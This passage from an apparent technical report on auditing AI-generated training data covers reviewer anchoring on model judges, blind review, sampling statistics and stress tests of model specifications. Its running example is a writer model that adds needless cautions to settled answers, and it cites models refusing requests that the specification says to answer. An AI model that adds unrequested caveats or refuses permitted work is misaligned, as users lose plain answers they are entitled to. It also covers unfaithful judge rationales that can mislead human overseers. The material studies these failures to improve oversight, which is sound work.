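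Physicians can also err by deferring too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

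To tell anchoring from justified deference, an experiment needs items that the model is known to get wrong, and people who judge the same items without seeing its answers. A high rate of agreement with wrong answers doesn't by itself show anchoring. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a model gave answers without explanations or sources, people accepted 78 percent of the wrong ones and 67 percent of the right ones. But the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so many participants might have given the same wrong answers without the model.

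*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used both kinds of comparison. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. People had written the claims to fool readers, so they were hard to judge from memory. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. The explanation began from a verdict, which was right for 78 percent of the claims. A last group saw one explanation arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether the model's single verdict was right.

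| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong, its explanation lowered people's accuracy from 49 percent, about what guessing would give, to 35 percent. Those 14 points are the anchoring. The 26 points that people gained when the model was right are the benefit of deferring to it. If the model is right on a share *p* of the items, showing its answer changes accuracy overall by

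*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss.

With these figures, showing the explanation helps whenever *p* is above 0.14/(0.26 + 0.14), or 35 percent. Deferring was therefore a good policy for judging as many claims correctly as possible, and the group with explanations raised its overall accuracy from 59 to 74 percent. But an audit exists to find the items on which the judge is wrong, and on those the reviewers did worse with explanations than they would have without them.

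A shared misreading also changes *p*. As in the earlier ten-rule example, a judge can be reliable on every rule except the one it misreads. Reviewers who learn to trust it on the other rules would trust it on the misread one too.

### What a rationale adds to a label

A judge's label might affect reviewers differently from its *rationale*, the reasons it gives for the label. Si and colleagues can't separate the two effects because their single explanations always included a verdict.

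A later experiment, reported in a 2024 paper by Wang, Kim and colleagues, tested the label and the explanation separately. Thomas and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that wrong labels from a model can lower human accuracy. Megagon, a company that builds annotation tools, published a summary of the experiment with one of the researchers. According to the summary, participants relabeled texts that a language model had already labeled. They saw either the text alone, the text with the model's label, or the text with the label and an explanation. Wrong labels made them less accurate. Adding the explanation made no difference on those texts, so the label seems to have caused the drop in accuracy.

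Explanations helped somewhat overall. Participants were most accurate with both a label and an explanation when they judged how two sentences were related, but the three treatments did not differ significantly when they judged what position a text took on an issue.

Other results give little reason to expect an explanation to protect a reviewer from a wrong verdict. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. A visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

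Si and colleagues asked participants how they reached their decisions. Among those who rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41 percent) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Participants who accepted wrong explanations often said the quotations looked convincing, or they knew nothing about the topic.

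A rationale can misread a rule and still be internally consistent. For example, a judge might write, "The assistant gives the right number and reminds the user that it could be mistaken, as the rule requires". Whoever wrote the rule would see the mistake at once, but a hired reviewer might learn the misreading from the rationale. A developer can get the benefit of rationales without teaching reviewers such mistakes by showing them to the rule's author, or by showing them to other reviewers only after they have judged the conversation.

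Rationales also may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five small models compare pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, but the researchers labeled one as a language model's work and the other as an older system's. The labels moved 29 to 51 percent of the judges' verdicts toward the choice that the label favored. Asking for structured reasoning made the shift larger for every judge. The reasoning apparently helped the judges justify what the label had suggested, so a reviewer persuaded by such a rationale hasn't learned much about the summaries.

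### Experts and errors of interpretation

Expertise seems to reduce anchoring but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

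| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so they include some benefit from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. A product that was wrong on 30 percent of cases would also probably lose its users' trust. The difference between the groups is still informative, because the most experienced radiologists were no better than the others when the suggestion was right but more than twice as likely as the novices to be correct when it was wrong.

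*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes another study that did have a baseline. In it, 223 health professionals made diagnoses in a simulation. Correct advice from an AI helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

How well reviewers catch errors depends on the kind of error as much as on the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had in fact written the figures and planted four kinds of error. People caught 82 percent of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that broke a definition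 in the instructions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the figure was correct, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21 percent of people judged it correctly.

Misreadings of a specification are most like the errors that people missed in the experiment. Anchoring may not be why they missed them. Every participant worked with suggestions, and the definitions might have been too hard for most of them even without them. Either way, a reviewer's good record of catching factual slips gives a developer no evidence that the same person would notice a misreading.

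Several plausible ways of making reviewers more careful had no clear effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers didn't improve accuracy. Requiring reviewers to type the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Attitude toward AI was the best predictor of performance. People who were skeptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The largest group, who hadn't taken the survey, performed about as well as the people who liked AI most.

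### Asking for a judgment first

The simplest remedy is *blind review*, in which the reviewer judges an item before seeing the model's label, score or rationale. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in an experiment with veterinary radiologists. Some saw an AI's findings along with the image, while others recorded a provisional decision before seeing the findings. Seeing the findings immediately led to more anchoring, although there was little anchoring on findings that could threaten the animal's life.

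People who decided before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed their minds, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In clinical work, that wastes good advice. It is less of a problem in an audit, because the developer needs the reviewer's provisional decision. The developer can record it, compare it with the judge's verdict, and send disagreements to whoever wrote the rule, without the reviewer and the judge having to agree.

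Whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own does not always matter for average accuracy. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order. But a developer can learn little from the average about the cases where the AI was wrong, where order should matter most.

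*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has a working design for the blind step. It selects messages that several models labeled differently, shuffles them, and asks experts to label each one and write a reason. The experts don't see any model's label or which label caused the message to be selected. A model then uses their reasons to revise the labeling guide. As with a panel, the experts spend their time on disputed items, but the models' disagreement doesn't influence them. Like any check limited to disputed items, the design misses mistakes that all the models share.

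Hiding only the source of a label protects less against anchoring than hiding the label itself. In the tutoring study by Ahtisham and colleagues, the person who settled disputed labels didn't know which ones came from Gemini, but still saw them before deciding. In the New York experiment, people followed unattributed suggestions about as readily as ones marked "from AI", so the suggestion itself seems to have mattered more than its origin.

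Blind labels can also show where a judge fails. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied what assistants do when a user disagrees with them, which is one of the situations missing from the 50,000 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B classified the responses on four questions. A human expert labeled 320 of them, and a second expert labeled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The two experts agreed 77.5 percent of the time (kappa 0.58). Where they agreed, the judge matched them on 84 to 96 percent of items for three of the four questions. On the fourth, which had four possible answers for what had happened to the assistant's original claim, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time. The match rose to 85.2 percent when the answers were reduced to whether the assistant had kept or dropped its claim. Experts who had seen the judge's answers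 might have accepted enough of them to hide this weakness.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found similar variation on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4's labels with labels from published social science that people had produced without GPT-4's help. Median accuracy across 27 tasks was 85 percent, but on nine of them GPT-4 missed more than half of the relevant cases or was wrong more than half the times it applied the label. Performance varied greatly even between tasks that used the same texts, so a good result on one rule doesn't mean GPT-4 will do well on the next.

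Fresh model reviewers, like people, need protection from anchoring. Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave model judges an earlier label along with each item. On one company's data, wrong labels blocked 48 percent of the corrections and turned about 10 percent of correct judgments into errors. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the label reduced the total effect. Passing the first judge's score to the second therefore makes the second judge somewhat less independent, and leaving the score out of the prompt takes no extra work.

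### Hidden verdicts, planted errors and opposed rationales

If a developer wants reviewers to see the judge's verdicts, perhaps because this helps them notice omissions, it can still hide the verdict on a random selection of items. Random selection makes the two groups comparable, so the difference in their rejection rates estimates the effect of showing verdicts. If reviewers reject 30 percent of conversations without a verdict and 12 percent with one, the verdicts are leading them either to drop valid objections or to avoid mistaken ones. Someone who knows the rule can find out which by reading a few of the conversations that reviewers rejected without seeing a verdict.

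Schroeder and colleagues measured anchoring this way, except that they assigned each person to one treatment. If a reviewer gets both treatments, then after a hundred displayed verdicts they may have learned the pattern in the judge's verdicts and apply it to the next blind item. Putting the blind items first avoids this.

Planted errors measure how often reviewers accept a verdict that is known to be wrong. For example, a developer can give a flawed conversation a score of 9 and see which reviewers object. Beck and colleagues used planted errors this way, but their results suggest that the errors don't make people more alert. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, and the two groups performed about equally well on the next seven. Telling people afterward which figures had been wrong might have helped, but the experiment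 did not test this.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing opposed rationales raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when the model's single verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when the verdict was right. Opposed rationales are therefore better than a single one only if the model is wrong on more than 14/(14 + 21), or 40 percent, of the items. Most judges are wrong less often than that on a random sample, but they may not be on disputed items. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the majority was wrong on 37 percent of the items that divided the panel, though that was a different task with newer models.

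For the leap-year answer, the developer would ask one model to argue that the caution follows the rule and another to argue that it breaks the rule. Even a model that shares the misreading could probably write the second argument if told to, which would introduce that reading to a reviewer who had never thought of it. But models can argue well for the wrong side. In Si and colleagues' experiment, about 42 percent of participants' comments showed them choosing whichever explanation seemed stronger, and some chose a false one because it was better written. Participants who read the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those who read opposed explanations when the model was wrong, and slightly better when it was right.

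*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that people decide what information an answer must contain and that a model only check whether it is there. It argues against both having people approve a model's decisions and leaving experts without help. Its design keeps the model's opinion out of the most important decision, the choice of criteria, though a person who sets the wrong criteria would still get the wrong answers. The paper bases its case for this design on the earlier evidence of anchoring.

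### What blind review costs

One small study suggests that reviewers work more slowly when they can't see the model's labels. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 short Polish texts. The annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the team removed the model's labels and asked them to label from scratch, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 percent longer. The team showed the labels again for the next 160 texts.

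That was a reasonable way to save time, but it is weak evidence that the labels had no influence. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, and involved only two annotators. In the final results, each annotator agreed slightly more with the model than with the other annotator. This could mean that the model's labels were close to the average opinion, or that both annotators had moved toward the model's labels.

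The extra time also depends on the task. Choosing among 24 labels without suggestions takes longer than approving a list. In the New York experiment, however, people without suggestions were faster. Reviewers who accept or reject a conversation make only one decision and spend most of their time reading, so hiding the score may add little time.

Blind review can take less time per flaw found even if it takes 50 percent longer per item. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes for a conversation with the judge's score on the screen and six without it. With the detection rates from the earlier example, each needless caution caught would take about 27 minutes with the score (4/0.15) and 10 minutes without it (6/0.6). In general, if blind review takes 50 percent longer per item, showing the score saves time per flaw found only if reviewers who see it still catch more than two-thirds of the flaws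 they would catch blind.

A developer can get these savings and still use the judge's help. Reviewers can record a blind verdict for each conversation, then see the judge's score and rationale only where the two disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the conversations and each disagreement takes two more minutes, the average review takes 24 seconds longer. Keeping both the blind verdict and any revised one on file matters more than which is used, because a blind verdict that the reviewer later withdrew may have been correct. OpenAI's test on "flawless" training answers lacked such a record.

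## Audit sampling: what a human review can establish and what it costs

People can read only a small part of a large data set. Reading 50,000 conversations at six minutes each would take 5,000 hours. A developer can instead have people read a random sample and estimate how common flaws are in the whole set, but the estimate depends on how well the reviewers recognize flaws.

### The chance of finding a flaw

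Suppose a share *p* of the conversations has a particular flaw, and a reviewer who reads one of these recognizes the flaw with probability *s*. A randomly chosen conversation then exposes the flaw with probability *ps*, and the chance that at least one of *n* conversations does so is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Suppose a flaw affects 0.5 percent of the data, or 250 of the 50,000 conversations. Reviewers who read a sample of 300 have a 78 percent chance of finding it if they always recognize it (*s* = 1), but only a 53 percent chance if they recognize it half the time. For a 95 percent chance, they would need to read 598 conversations in the first case and 1,197 in the second.

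The detection rate *s* depends on the type of flaw. At the rates Beck and colleagues found in their greenhouse-gas experiment, 300 reviews would have a 71 percent chance of exposing a flaw present in 0.5 percent of examples if it resembled a spelling error (*s* = 0.82), and a 37 percent chance if it resembled a broken definition (*s* = 0.31).

A second reviewer for each conversation raises *s*, but the same money could pay for reading more conversations. If each reviewer independently recognizes half the flaws, two reviewers reading the same 150 conversations have a 43 percent chance of exposing the flaw, compared with the 53 percent chance above if they read 300 different ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Dorner and Hardt that also favors reviewing more conversations once, under particular assumptions, for large labeling budgets. Double reviews are still useful for measuring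 how often reviewers disagree.

Grouping the data can help much more. Suppose all 250 flawed conversations are among the 500 that concern one rule. A random sample of 300 would include only about three of those 500. If the developer groups the conversations by rule and has people read ten from each group, they will find at least one flawed conversation in this group's sample 99.9 percent of the time. This method, called *stratified sampling*, suits misreadings because they tend to cluster on particular rules. It can't reveal situations that are absent from the data, so finding those requires a coverage list.

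### What a clean sample shows

Data can contain flaws even when reviewers find none in a sample. By the *rule of three*, if reviewers find no flaws in *n* items, the 95 percent upper limit on the flaws' frequency is about 3/*n*. For 300 items the limit is 1 percent, because if 1 percent of the data were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain no flaws only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is 500 of the 50,000 conversations. If reviewers recognize only half of the flaws, the limit doubles to 1,000.

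A large data set may contain many errors even if a random sample of it contains none. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, checked 200 random records from the 980,323 that an early screening step had dropped. None belonged in the survey. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound is still about 14,700 wrongly dropped records, almost as many as the 14,767 in the final collection. The true number may be far lower, but showing that it was below 1 percent of the final collection would have required an error-free sample of about 20,000 records.

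Estimating an error rate also requires larger samples than many teams use. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024), Klie, Haladjian and colleagues note that projects usually pick a sample size without justifying it. For a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5 percent, they calculate that a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 reduces it to 2.75 points.

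Klie and colleagues recommend *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing that tests only whether a batch is good enough. One of their plans accepts at least 99 percent of batches with a 1 percent error rate and at most 10 percent of batches with a 3 percent error rate. In the most efficient version, reviewers check items one at a time and stop once the evidence is clear. The team simulated this version on two data sets with known errors. For a set of news sentences with a 6.4 percent error rate, reviewers would stop after 92 items on average, whereas estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would take at least 803. For film reviews with a 2 percent error rate, which falls between the plan's two thresholds, they would stop after 462 items on average. A developer that generates data in batches could use such a plan to abandon a bad batch early.

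### The trap in reviewing only what a judge flags

Developers often have people review the items that a judge has flagged, because these contain more flaws. This *targeted review* is a good way to find flaws, but not to estimate how many the dataset contains.

Suppose a developer is looking for factual errors in the 50,000 conversations, and a judge flags 2,000 of them. People review a random 200 of the flagged conversations and a random 400 of the rest.

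| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Found bad | Estimated bad in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 48,000 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 960 |
| Total | 50,000 | 600 | 128 | 2,160 |

The judge therefore caught about 1,200 of 2,160 bad conversations, a recall of 56 percent. If people had reviewed only flagged conversations, they would have learned that 60 percent of the flags were right, but they would have learned nothing about the other 960 bad conversations. The developer might have deleted the flagged conversations and believed the rest were clean.

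Klie and colleagues warn of this bias in error rates based on automatically detected errors. Kohli found that unanimous panels of judges can be wrong, so accepted items are worth reviewing even when several judges agree.

Combining the two samples without weights would also mislead, because it would give a rate of 21 percent (128 of 600) when the estimated rate is 4.3 percent. Each reviewed conversation has to be weighted by the number of conversations it represents, which is 10 for a flagged conversation and 120 for any other. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, weights its audit this way. A judge had sorted 48,876 results into irrelevant, partly relevant and relevant, and people who couldn't see its verdicts gave 900 ratings of results from these groups.

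The estimate of 960 is rough because it rests on eight bad conversations. An exact 95 percent interval for 8 in 400 is about 0.9 to 3.9 percent, or roughly 420 to 1,870 conversations. If the flagged group contains 1,200 bad conversations, the judge's recall could be anywhere from 39 to 74 percent. Further reviews should therefore go mostly to conversations the judge accepted, even though reviewers will find only one bad conversation in 50.

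The judge's flags still improve the estimate if they are used carefully. A simple random sample would need about 880 reviews to estimate the total as precisely as these 600 do. Dividing the reviews poorly can lose this advantage. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Dividing the audit in proportion to each group's size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Most of the answers belonged to a few large groups, so taking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, worse than the 2.8 points expected from ignoring the groups.

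### Correcting a judge's scores with a few human labels

A developer may already have a judge's score for every conversation. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), uses a small number of human labels to correct the average of many model scores. For an average, the estimate is

judge's average over all items + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labeled items.

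Suppose the judge's scores for the 50,000 conversations average 9.1 out of 10. People then score a random 300 of them without seeing the judge's scores. On those 300, the judge averages 9.0 and people average 7.8, so the judge scores 1.2 points too high. Subtracting 1.2 from 9.1 gives a corrected average of 7.9 for the full set.

The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that people label a random sample of the same data. Labeling only suspicious-looking conversations would give the wrong correction. When the judge has scored far more items than people have, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from how much the gap between the judge's score and the human score varies from item to item. Correcting an erratic judge that is right on average therefore takes far more human labels than correcting one that always scores exactly 1.2 points too high.

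Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with a model's predictions and 449 without. A question about gene expression required 764 labels instead of 900. When they treated the predictions as correct, the confidence interval missed the true value in every test.

Because the method corrects only the average score, a developer could use it to learn that the data are worse than the judge's scores suggest, but not to identify which conversations to remove.

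### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such corrections can save when people and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. With any unbiased method and random sampling, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many items the judge scores. Their main theorem covers a judge that is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. More exactly, the judge has to agree with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

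For alignment data, the evaluated model is the writer, and its score is the share of its conversations that are sound. The limit is easiest to explain when flaws are rare. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad conversations, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches bad conversations, so at most half of its flags are right. For rare flaws, ρ² is roughly the share of flags that are right multiplied by the judge's recall, so it can't be much above one half even if the judge catches every bad conversation.

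In the worked audit, the judge makes an estimated 1,760 mistakes (800 false alarms and 960 misses), while the writer produced 2,160 bad conversations, so the judge is slightly better than the theorem assumes. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each human label used in prediction-powered inference can replace at most 2/ε ordinary labels. Here that raises the limit from 2 to about 2.5. But the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is only 0.56, so each label replaces about 1.45. Cutting the human labels to a tenth would require a judge with at most 432 mistakes, and even that might not be enough.

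This weakness does not show up in agreement rates. The judge in the audit agrees with people on 96.5 percent of conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 95.7 percent and would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

On two public benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible if the developer has enough data to train a specialized judge, or if checking an answer is much easier than writing it. Checking whether a leap-year answer contains the number 366 is easy, but deciding whether an answer about the wedding weather conveys the right amount of doubt may be about as hard as writing one. The main theorem also doesn't cover stratified sampling, though in their tests it rarely helped a judge do much better.

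Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results with newer models and a different correction. They used human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts right answers (*s*) and wrong ones (*f*), then calculated the true accuracy as

(share accepted − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 exam questions, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a model being judged. In only six pairings did using the judge's verdicts and correcting them with human labels take fewer labels than a direct random audit, and the largest saving was 31 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 percent of its verdicts about GPT-5.5, but correcting those verdicts would take four times as many labels as auditing the answers directly. On questions with images, no pairing saved any labels.

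Some of this inefficiency arises because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, though they are also direct evidence of accuracy. Dorner and colleagues describe a version of prediction-powered inference that gives a poor judge little or no weight. With the ideal weight, it never does worse than the human labels alone. But a developer has to estimate that weight, and Choi and colleagues cite work showing that this can add considerable uncertainty when there are few labels.

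### Hours and money

Code reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique for McAleese and colleagues. At that pace, 300 reviews take 250 hours. Reading a short conversation and accepting or rejecting it should be much quicker, perhaps six minutes. The table assumes that reviewers cost $50 an hour, an illustrative figure rather than a market rate. Specialists may cost several times as much.

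| Audit | Reviews | At 6 minutes each | At 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample with a 1% upper limit | 300 | 30 hours, $1,500 | 250 hours, $12,500 |
| Worked audit of flagged and other conversations | 600 | 60 hours, $3,000 | 500 hours, $25,000 |
| 95% chance of exposing a 0.5% flaw that reviewers recognize half the time | 1,197 | 120 hours, $6,000 | 998 hours, $49,900 |
| Every conversation | 50,000 | 5,000 hours, $250,000 | 41,667 hours, $2.1 million |

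A model's verdict costs far less than a human's. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or about 4 cents each. The single pass priced earlier for panels came to about 2 cents per conversation at 2024 rates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) cautions that comparisons between cheap and expensive judges quickly go out of date, because prices, prompt lengths and hidden reasoning change the cost ratio.

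Cheap verdicts save money only if they replace enough human labels. Using token prices from October 2026, Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label above which a judge saves money. For the six pairings that saved labels, the thresholds were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $50 an hour, a six-minute review costs $5, above five of these thresholds, and a 50-minute review costs about $42, above all six. For the other 50 pairings, no label price would make the judge worthwhile by this method.

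In the worked audit, using the judge's verdicts saves about 270 human reviews, worth about $1,400 at six minutes per review or $11,400 at 50 minutes. Having the judge score the data costs about $1,000 at 2 cents per conversation, but there is no extra cost if the pipeline already has a judge that scores everything.

### When the reviewers misread the rule

All these calculations assume that the human verdicts are either correct or wrong at a known rate. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), two people independently reviewed 90 of 1,400 benchmark tasks whose labels had already been through two rounds of review by language models. The reviewers didn't see the labels, and the final decisions changed only two labels. The paper states that this result "does not include error in human judgments".

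A developer can use planted errors to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes, then adjust for them. The formula that Choi and colleagues apply to judges also works for people, with the shares of conversations that reviewers reject in place of the shares that judges accept. Suppose reviewers recognize every factual error but also wrongly reject 1 percent of sound conversations. Since they rejected 2 percent of the unflagged conversations, the estimated number of bad ones would fall from 960 to about 485.

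This adjustment fails when the reviewers and the writer share a misreading, because it can affect the planted errors too. Suppose they both misread "say how sure you are" in the same way. The reviewers would approve the 48,000 conversations with a caution and reject the 2,000 without one. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the rejected conversations, so the reviewers would estimate that 4 percent of the data are flawed, give or take 2.2 percentage points. But 1,400 of those 2,000 conversations are the plain answers about settled matters that the developer wanted. A sample of 3,000 would narrow the margin to 0.7 points but would not correct for the misreading.

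Correcting a judge with these labels would make its average match the reviewers' misreading, and comparing the judge with the labels afterward wouldn't reveal the problem. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a paper on measuring the prevalence of categories of online content, similarly notes that any error remaining in its reference labels also affects the cheaper system calibrated against them, so comparing the two doesn't detect it.

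The detection formula also assumes that a reviewer has an independent chance of recognizing the flaw in each conversation. But when the flaw comes from misreading a rule, a reviewer tends to see it nearly every time or not at all, depending on whether they misread the rule too. If half of the available reviewers misread it, a single reviewer has a 50 percent chance of exposing the needless cautions, whether they read 30 conversations or 30,000. Dividing 300 conversations among five reviewers raises the chance to 97 percent without adding hours, as long as the reviewers interpret the rule independently.

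A developer can also treat hired reviewers as another imperfect judge and have the rule's author check a random sample of their verdicts. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to crowdworkers as well as models, so hired reviewers might not save the rule's author much time in estimating a precise error rate. Finding a widespread misreading of the rule takes far less work. About 67 percent of the 50,000 conversations add a needless caution to a settled answer, so the rule's author has a 99.6 percent chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of five.

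## Stress tests of the specification: counterexamples and held-out interpretations

The rule's author can spot the needless caution quickly because the writer added it even to answers about leap years. If all 50,000 conversations had been about open questions, such as the weather at a wedding, a caution would have been roughly right in every one. The author could then have read hundreds without learning that the writer would also add a caution when saying that a leap year has 366 days. To expose a misreading like this, a developer needs cases where the misreading and the intended rule call for different answers.

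### Cases that separate two rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about different specifications. One specification explained a liking for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other by pro-American values. They then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese, and each model adopted the value in its specification. The conversations fit both values, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading them. A question about an expensive American product would have shown which value each model had adopted.

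*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games that test how well models infer rules, avoids this ambiguity by including pairs of examples in which one attribute changes while the other stays fixed. Without such pairs, the examples wouldn't show whether two attributes matter separately or only in combination.

People often fail to look for cases that would prove them wrong. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "increasing even numbers" and tried 8-10-12 got a yes and learned little, while 1-2-3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. For every triple that fit their current guess, these six had proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, while the others had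 proposed 0.24.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 11 language models and new rules, and the models also mostly proposed triples that fit their guesses. Telling the models to consider opposites or complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent among the six that reasoned before answering. Among the other five, one of the two instructions helped a little and the other made results worse. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also found, in 1,200 similar games, that models running mostly confirming tests were much less likely to find the rule.

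A confirming test can still expose a guess that is too broad. The writer in the running example would offer a cautious leap-year answer as good, and the rule's author would reject it. But a judge with the same misreading would accept it, so someone who knows what the developer meant must still judge even a well-chosen case.

### Conflicts between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for problem cases without starting from a suspected misreading. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in conversations with Claude. For each pair, one of three models wrote a user request that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The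 models also wrote versions of each request that leaned toward one value or the other, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The team scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), using a scale that Claude 4 Opus wrote for each request. The disagreement score is

*D* = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value.

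The team counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Half of the models scoring 1 and half scoring 4 would give exactly 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement points to faults in a specification on the Model Spec, the published rules that OpenAI trains its models to follow. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole document and decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind, where "flagged" means the majority did not find an answer compliant.

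| Requests | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When all five answers fail, Zhang and colleagues suspect the Model Spec, because varied answers to a clear rule should include at least one that complies. All five failed on 0.7 percent of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7 percent of those with the most. The team read examples and found contradictions in the spec. In some examples, refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering broke a safety rule.

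Disagreement therefore seems useful for choosing what people should read, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Requests that divide models may be harder, which would produce more violations even of a clear specification. The result also depends heavily on the judges. When an objection from any one judge was enough to flag an answer, all five answers failed on 49.4 percent of the most divisive requests instead of 9.7 percent.

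### Judges that read the same rule differently

Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues summarize the judges' agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends the earlier correction for chance to more than two judges. On average, the three judges flagged 40 percent of answers. Two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 percent. The actual pairs agreed on 67.5, 72.4 and 76.8 percent, an average of about 72.25 percent, so

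κ = (0.7225 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

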